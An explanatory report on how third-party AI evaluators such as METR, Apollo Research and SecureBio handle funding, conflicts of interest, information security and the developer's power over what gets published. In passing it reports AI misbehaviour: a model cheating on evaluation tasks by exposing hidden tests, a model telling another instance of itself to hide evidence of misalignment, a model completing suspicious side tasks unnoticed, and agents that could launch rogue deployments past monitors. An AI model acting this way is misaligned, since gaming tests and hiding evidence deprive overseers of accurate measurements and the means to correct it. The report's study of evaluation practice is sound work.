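# Research integrity and information security norms for AI evaluation organisations

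## What AI evaluators do and why others must be able to trust them

An AI evaluator is an organisation or team that tests AI models and reports what they can do or how they behave. Evaluators who work on severe risks test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or do AI research with so little human help that its developer, the company that built it, loses control of the process. Developers run many such tests themselves. In a third-party evaluation, another organisation runs them. Without third-party evaluations, the public learns about the dangers mostly from the companies that sell the models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes this as the current situation in the United States.

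The best-documented third-party evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). Another nonprofit, SecureBio, works on biological risks. Some evaluators are businesses, such as the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names alongside METR and SecureBio. Governments also run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and academic groups publish tests, usually of models that anyone can already use.

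AI evaluators do rather different jobs. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but it gives the public much less information to rely on.

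### From informal pilots to desks inside the company

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and reported on them in March 2023. It became a separate organisation and took its present name that December. Some people took the early tests for audits, so in 2024 METR clarified that it had not audited either model. The pilots ran under non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect deployment. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a particular task), and they never had the version that OpenAI released. That version had a longer context and solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in the tests.

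Since then METR has moved from testing single models towards judging companies' whole case for safety. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, using both redacted and unredacted drafts. A pilot across four developers followed in early 2026. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, this is the highest of three access tiers, and only METR has it so far. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

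### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a good case to follow because METR (2026) was unusually frank about what went badly.

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the public summary. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. An evaluator that gives up the right to publish at this stage may not realise what it has lost until it has a result the developer doesn't want published.

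OpenAI then gave METR API access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers. OpenAI supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. This was far more than ARC Evals had in 2023, though access can still fall short in ways that are hard to see from outside. Testing a weakened or outdated version makes a model look safer than it is, and an evaluator mostly has to take questionnaire answers on trust. METR also raised the question of whether further training was teaching OpenAI's models to avoid getting caught. No test of this kind could settle that question, and answering it takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

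METR next tested Sol to measure its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated, which caused serious problems for the evaluation. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. The test may be partly responsible, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence the rate.

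So the analysis turned on a choice about what to do with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR could have truthfully published any one of these rows alone, and each would have given readers a very different idea of the model. It published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, it had been able to give a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

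METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The inference seems reasonable, but it meant that an independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's numbers for its conclusion about risk. This may well happen more often, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

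OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential material and leave its safety conclusions alone, and it reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A developer with such a right could soften or block a damaging finding, and readers would have trouble telling whether it had.

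METR published its summary on 26 June 2026. Timing matters at this step because a sound finding can arrive after the decision it concerns. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 12 March, about five weeks after the model's release.

The developer makes the final decision to release a model. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, "informed by the testing described here", a phrase that leaves open how much weight any one test carried. An evaluator's dissent does not by itself stop the developer. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the August edition. It agreed that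 catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both reviews put a disagreement on the public record, but Anthropic could decide whether to act on them.

### What evaluators hold

Work of this kind leaves an evaluator in possession of things that other people would like to have.

- Access to unreleased models, or to versions without safeguards. It usually depends on an API key, a secret string that lets its holder use a model on someone's account. A thief with the right key would not need to break into the developer at all.
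- Company secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end it puts the capabilities of non-public models, the timing of evaluations and even the name of the developer it is working with. A rival who learns that a test has begun can guess that a release is near.
- Unpublished tests. If the tasks and answers leak into training data, later models may score well from memory, and the test stops measuring what it was built to measure.
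- Hazardous findings. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026, of three weeks each, in which outside testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both turned up novel vulnerabilities. Until the companies fix them, a full write-up would double as instructions for getting past the monitors.

Attackers stole an API key from METR in 2026, though the key was only for public models. The risk of theft gives developers their own reason to ask whether they can trust an evaluator. A company that expects leaks will share less, and the public will get a less thorough evaluation.

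### Two meanings of "integrity"

Research integrity means being honest, using sound methods, disclosing interests and correcting errors, so that others can trust the findings. Information security means protecting information and systems from people or programs that would read, alter or disable them without permission. Security specialists also use the word "integrity", but they mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. They list it beside confidentiality (nobody has read it without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it). "Data integrity" is a clearer name for the security sense.

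Research integrity and information security can fail independently. If someone tampers with an honest evaluator's logs, the evaluator will publish a false result in good faith. Keeping perfect logs also doesn't prevent a dishonest evaluator from reporting only the flattering results.

In AI testing, the model itself may tamper with the evidence. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR during the Sol evaluation included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. In October 2026 METR argued that, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, people should treat the tools they use to observe those systems as security-critical infrastructure. Data integrity is therefore partly a matter of research method for an evaluator, because a score means little if the model could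 edit the record that produced it.

### What research codes ask, and why openness is hard here

Evaluators can draw on research integrity codes that universities and funders have already written. A typical one is the *Code of Practice for Research* (2025) from the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), which applies to every discipline and states only general principles. Under the code, researchers should set out their design and analysis in advance. They should declare competing interests, and should not go ahead with the work if an interest seriously threatens its validity. They should report all findings, including null results, accurately, completely and within a reasonable time. Misconduct includes fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and the suppression of relevant results, but not honest error.

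Much of this applies directly to AI evaluation. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating attempts before it tested Sol, and it reported the result under that rule alongside the results under alternative rules, which roughly fits the code's aims.

Other parts of the UKRIO code fit AI evaluation badly. UKRIO tells organisations to make sure that sponsors and funders do not suppress findings or shape how researchers present them. A developer that supplies access but no money is not obviously a sponsor or a funder, yet it may hold a stronger veto than any funder. UKRIO says that researchers under pressure should take the matter to the appropriate person in their own organisation, but this helps little when the organisation signed the agreement that created the pressure. UKRIO also asks researchers to make the data behind a publication available to others, "subject to any existing agreements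 on confidentiality". An evaluator bound by a broad non-disclosure agreement could comply and still publish nothing that anyone else can check. Evaluators have begun to write their own standards, including AEF-1, partly to deal with such terms.

The confidentiality exception is important because codes like this one rely on other researchers to catch the first team's mistakes. Someone who doubts the Sol result can learn something by rerunning public tests on the released model, but they cannot get the railfree version, the raw reasoning or the private tasks.

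Outsiders lose even this partial check when the evidence comes from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so outsiders can neither repeat the measurement nor dispute METR's interpretation. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

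Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was assessing. This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to an honest developer and to one with something to hide.

People accept confidential audits in other fields. A financial auditor, for example, sees books that shareholders never see, but applies public accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that AI evaluation is ready for this model. Cotra points out that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not yet make standardised safety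 claims that an outsider could verify or refute. If that is right, readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty, and the field loses the open debate over evidence that it needs to develop settled methods.

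## Money, equity and access: keeping the evaluator independent of the developer

People who must trust an evaluator's judgement will want to know about its ties to the developer. Money is the obvious tie, but an evaluator can depend heavily on a developer that has never paid it.

A fee pays for a particular evaluation. One fee may not matter much, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. A grant funds an organisation's wider work rather than a particular test. Developers also give evaluators free model usage, usually as tokens, the small chunks of text by which they measure and bill usage. An AI agent can use many tokens in a few hours, so free usage may be worth a lot of money.

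An evaluator's employees may also own equity (shares or similar rights) in the company being tested. Koivula and Tlaie think this is particularly likely in AI, because some of the people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. Employees who hope to work for a developer in the future also have a reason to avoid annoying it.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which a developer can usually withdraw. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Early on, METR called in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* for formal access commitments. Better access can deepen the dependence, since the six METR employees with Anthropic laptops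 have more to lose if Anthropic asks for the laptops back.

### Three evaluators' policies

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all published rules on conflicts of interest, but they disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo, a London-based evaluator, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should follow larger, established industries, in which evaluators get fair pay. It presents this as an interim arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. METR takes no money from AI companies, and SecureBio recovers its costs from some developers.

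| | Apollo Research | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for an assessment | Generally requests fair market value | Accepts none | Requests its costs in some engagements, takes nothing in others |
| Payment that depends on the result | Refuses | Takes no payment of any kind | Refuses |
| Other support | Refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Refuses AI company funding and donations from frontier company employees; uses free tokens | Gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research |
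| Staff and other interests | Takes anyone with a financial interest off that evaluation | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment |

Apollo's most useful clause is probably its refusal of separate grants, because an evaluator with only one kind of contract has less to lose from an unfavourable report than one that also earns money from the developer in other ways. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

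The clause on fair market value is harder to apply. Few organisations buy or sell this kind of evaluation, so nobody really knows the market price, and a developer could overpay the evaluator through the contract. Publishing the fee would let outsiders judge whether it seems reasonable.

Apollo's recusal rule, as worded, also has a gap. It covers only people with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, so someone who holds Anthropic shares could apparently still evaluate an OpenAI model, although a damaging report on OpenAI might benefit Anthropic. A stricter rule would cover shares in any leading developer, but a small evaluator that hires from AI companies might then have trouble staffing its projects.

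METR can afford to refuse fees because it has donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes risk assessments and the investigation of AI incidents. It had estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because commitments can run over several years, but METR clearly depends less on its next contract than a small commercial evaluator would.

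Free tokens are the exception in METR's policy. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The defence is that an evaluator has to run the model somehow, and paying full price would send donors' money to the companies under test. This is a good argument for using free tokens in evaluations, but a weaker one for using them in METR's other research, which would become more expensive if a developer stopped supplying them.

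SecureBio states in every public report whether it received funding for the work, and presents this disclosure as part of how it meets AEF-1. Readers can therefore see whether it was paid, but they would also want to know how much.

A recent grant further strains SecureBio's approach. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its Detection division, which looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. That is more than four times the $4 million over three years listed in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*. SecureBio explains in *Building a three day early warning* that only Detection may spend the grant and that the team evaluating AI models has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant also places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Apollo would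 have had to refuse such a grant if it counted the foundation as part of OpenAI, and METR would probably have refused it too.

Separate budgets make it harder for a funder to pressure the AI team, but the organisation could still lose its next grant over a harsh report on an OpenAI model. There is some evidence that SecureBio has resisted this pressure so far. In April 2026, while the grant was pending, its AI team assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also at OpenAI's expense, and still published serious concerns. On several benchmarks, the model seemed to decline a dangerous question, then solved a closely related problem whose answer revealed much the same information. This is encouraging, but it is one report, and a gradual softening over several years would be much harder to notice.

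### Does payment bias the findings?

The argument against letting developers pay runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time.
2. The developer prefers favourable findings and can tell which evaluators tend to produce them.
3. The evaluator needs repeat business.
4. Evaluation involves enough judgement that an evaluator can favour its client without lying.
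5. Outsiders are unlikely to notice.

Therefore, paid evaluators will tend to make models look safer than they are, even if nobody commits fraud.

Kalkar and colleagues support this with the history of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency wouldn't give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, securities built on risky mortgages turned out to be worth far less than their ratings implied.

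The point about judgement applies strongly to AI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the lowest of METR's three estimates and defended it on technical grounds. Outsiders without the same access would have struggled to detect this.

Developers may not always want favourable findings. A company that hires a tester to break into its own monitoring system gains little if the tester finds nothing, because any holes will still be there. The incentive to flatter is probably much stronger when an evaluator publicly judges whether a model is safe to release. So a fee for private security testing seems less worrying than a fee for a published risk assessment, even when the same evaluator does both.

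Banks needed a credit rating from some agency to sell their securities, but most AI developers can also release a model without any outside evaluation. A developer that dislikes its evaluator can therefore stop inviting evaluators, and it can drop an unpaid evaluator as easily as a paid one.

Evaluators who accept fees mainly reply that unpaid evaluators aren't independent either. The best evidence for this comes from METR, which took no fee for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the project. METR let any company drop out silently until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.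 In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often just good editing, but the companies' goodwill still influenced what it wrote.

The dependence also shows in what METR evaluates. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR labels 19 of them as partnerships with companies, and the other three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can test downloadable models without the developer's help, but it needs a company's cooperation to review its internal evidence.

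Donors may also have preferences about what an evaluator finds. A foundation that gives money because it fears AI catastrophes might be more pleased with an alarming report than a reassuring one, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Some donors also invest in AI companies. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led a large investment round in Anthropic in 2021. There is no sign that this has softened METR's reviews of Anthropic, which have publicly disagreed with the company more than once. However, a policy of refusing donations from a company's employees does not cover donations from its investors.

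The reply shows that refusing fees is not enough, but fees still add pressure, because a paid evaluator also needs access and so has two reasons to keep the developer happy. If OpenAI stopped working with METR, METR could still pay its staff and test public models, whereas an evaluator that earned half its income from OpenAI might have to make people redundant. METR's policy seems stronger for published risk assessments, although few other evaluators could raise $71 million to follow it.

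### FrontierMath and late disclosure

METR and SecureBio both promise to disclose conflicts of interest that they can't remove. Disclosure helps only if people hear about the conflict before they rely on the work, which did not happen with FrontierMath.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded the project. Epoch added an acknowledgement of the funding to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

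OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a holdout set so that it could check later scores independently. But when OpenAI announced the o3 result, Epoch had no independent score to compare with it.

Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was paying for the work. After a public complaint in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised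 to tell future contributors more clearly about funding and access from the start.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, far below the score OpenAI had reported in December. Several differences could innocently explain the gap. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But late disclosure made these explanations harder to accept, because readers had just learnt that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

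A ban on outcome-contingent fees would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI paid for the problems regardless of how its models scored. It would have helped more to have rules that evaluators refuse any contract that stops them from naming their funder, and that they keep the answers from the funder. SecureBio already does much to keep answers from developers. It shares its holdout tasks with nobody outside the organisation, and when it runs private evaluations for developers, it withholds the solutions and scoring information for its other tasks too.

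### What happened when auditors stopped working for the audited

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can change what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

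Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the improvement.

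This is strong evidence for the package as a whole, but it doesn't show what random assignment and central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. That matters because some parts of the package transfer to AI better than others.

Central payment would be the easiest to copy, because an evaluator can invoice a fund as easily as a developer such as OpenAI. This would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract.

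Random assignment is more difficult. One competent technician can measure a chimney about as well as another, but METR and SecureBio can't replace each other on their respective subjects of loss of control and virology. A fund could choose at random among the organisations qualified for a given type of test, but at present there might be only one or two. Over time, each evaluator would also still work with the same few developers repeatedly.

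Repeat measurements would be harder still. A chimney has a true emission level, which a second technician can measure soon afterwards with the same instruments, but Sol's time horizon has no equivalent true value. Paying for accuracy makes little sense until evaluators agree on what counts as an accurate answer. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests and check whether the first team had followed its own plan, as long as the developer gave both teams access.

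The law also required the Gujarat plants to have an audit, and the regulator could punish them for what the audit found. Most AI developers can still decline an outside evaluation.

### A common fund for assessments

Two proposals would apply central payment to AI. They differ mainly in whether companies could refuse to contribute.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the companies together and provide the first money. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that this would be between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors.

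Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make payment compulsory. Under their scheme, one body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would consider price only among bids that were good enough on expertise, staffing and security. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose a more favourable one.

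The payment rules address accuracy fairly sensibly. Evaluators would be paid as they completed each stage, provided that qualified people had done the work and had followed the approved plan or justified any changes. They would get no bonus for a favourable result, and none for finding more failures, since that might encourage them to exaggerate. Part of the fund would pay for replication and retesting, the nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto it.

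Judging by earlier attempts, a compulsory fund looks better than a voluntary one. Kalkar and colleagues compare several existing funding models. US public companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, or face legal action. Meta instead put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content. But the board still depends on Meta for top-ups.

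AI developers have already tried pooling money on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the four founding companies and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million. Koivula and Tlaie would expect about that much from a single company at the low end of their range. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum has also supported useful evaluation work. Its *Latest from the FMF* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, among the Forum's completed projects. But funding a benchmark, which embarrasses no particular company, is a much easier test of a voluntary fund than paying for a report that tells one of the founders to delay a release.

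Pooling also creates a new risk that companies will influence the fund's rules and lower the standard for every evaluator at once. Although they compete with one another, they may all prefer cheap, undemanding assessments. Today, by contrast, a donor can still support METR when the companies would rather not. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent such influence by keeping companies out of the administrator's governance and having a public body approve its budget. Much of this system does not exist yet, and until it has a good record, keeping independent donations alongside any common fund would be safer than replacing them.

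A fund would not by itself give anyone access. The developer might still offer the fund's chosen evaluator only the public version of the model. Any law that makes companies pay would also need to make them cooperate, or evaluators would keep protecting their relationships with developers, much as METR did in early 2026.

Evaluation staff would still own shares in developers and hope for jobs with them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors who work with a single company rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Rotation can lose useful experience with a company. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report drew on several earlier reviews of the same company, and a newcomer would have needed time to learn which questions to ask. One compromise would be to rotate the people who lead a review more often than the organisation that carries it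 out.

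## Who decides what is published

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still have signed away the right to publish its findings. To report freely, it needs analytic autonomy, meaning control over its methods, analysis and the wording of its conclusions. A developer that has shared confidential information will usually, and reasonably, want to read the report before publication. The evaluator's degree of autonomy depends on what the developer can do after reading it.

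Correcting facts is the most harmless power, and evaluators have good reason to accept this kind of help. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6, it worried about the model's high score on a test of completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more worried that other experiments in Anthropic's report had undetected errors.

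A developer may also have the power to redact confidential material before publication. METR's Lucas Sato has listed what METR redacted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a questionnaire OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

Analytic autonomy rules out letting a developer approve an evaluator's conclusions. If a developer can veto a report, readers see only the conclusions that the developer was willing to tolerate. Even an unused veto can affect a report, because an evaluator that wants its work published has a reason to avoid conclusions the developer might block.

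In practice these powers overlap. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the right to block risk conclusions that relied on non-public information. This was a rule about secrets, but it could have worked as a veto. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A follow-up story, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, identifies the main difficulty, which is that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about risk.

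SecureBio has written the clearest rules for separating an evaluator's power over a report from the developer's. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see each report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement beside the company's, so that readers need not rely on the company's summary of SecureBio's findings.

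These rules are hard to reconcile with SecureBio's current work for Anthropic, which SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's permission. NDTV reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and that Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to make a good impression. Anthropic could also hide an unfavourable finding at least as well by withholding approval as by redacting it. Anthropic may well approve whatever SecureBio writes, but a published rule on analytic autonomy protects readers only if the evaluator's contracts are consistent with it.

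### Reasons for keeping something back

Evaluators and developers withhold material for four main reasons, and the norms accept all of them except the avoidance of embarrassment.

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for redactions in METR's reviews of Anthropic. The redacted passages in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from these details.

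Hazardous detail is material that could help someone cause harm, such as a step in making a pathogen more dangerous. SecureBio decides whether material is hazardous by checking it against the BioTIER refusal set (presumably a list of requests that a model should refuse), consulting people from academia, civil society and governments, or doing both. The developer doesn't make this decision, which is sensible because it could otherwise call any result that made it look bad too dangerous to publish.

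Evaluators who withhold hazardous details should rarely withhold the conclusion too. The more dangerous a model is, the more evidence an evaluator has to hold back, so a careless rule would produce the least public information about the most dangerous models. An evaluator can usually describe the finding in terms general enough to be safe. For example, readers don't need to see the questions to understand SecureBio's concern that GPT-5.5 declined dangerous questions and then solved closely related ones. Security flaws are a little different because they can be fixed, so an evaluator can publish the general finding at once and the details after the repair.

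Evaluators also withhold details to protect their tests. SecureBio reports overall summary statistics so that developers can't optimise their models for particular tasks.

Avoiding embarrassment differs from the other reasons for redaction because it applies only to unfavourable findings. A training method is just as valuable to a competitor, and a recipe for a toxin just as hazardous, whether the model is found to be safe or dangerous. If developers could remove whatever embarrassed them, readers would learn very little from a favourable report, because any unfavourable findings would have been removed. One way to examine a proposed redaction is to ask whether the developer would still want it if the same passage supported a favourable conclusion.

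Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of restriction, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely has to justify it. This is a good default for research that might turn out to be hazardous, since nobody can take back a publication. It works less well for bad news about a client, because Apollo can stay silent without giving a reason. Apollo does commit to communicating its findings truthfully and refuses work that would misrepresent them, but it could keep those commitments and still leave a result unpublished. The default would be safer if it covered only the details, and Apollo had to justify withholding the basic conclusion of any completed evaluation.

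### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

METR's attempt to assess four competing companies at once is the most fully documented case of an evaluator negotiating over publication. The plan dates from November 2025, when METR proposed to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than model by model, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and, as METR describes it, went as follows:

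1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. It could redact or anonymise anything non-public that concerned it.
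4. METR wrote the public report. The agreements gave no company the right to approve it.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft, as a notice and not as a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against security measures. Some earlier agreements would have required METR to submit a conclusion like this for approval, but for this report it needed permission only for the confidential evidence.

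The report opens with a redaction summary, in which METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. But METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported key claims, and METR neither qualified the summary nor mentioned these cuts elsewhere. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary how much more persuasive the full evidence would have been to someone who started out sceptical.

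Anonymity can also mean that no particular company comes under public pressure to fix a weakness, because readers know only that one of the four companies has it.

The pilot's weakest feature was the "silent exit" option, which let a company leave unannounced, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the public report. The private reports came before this approval, so a company could apparently read what METR had found about it and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth took part and left.

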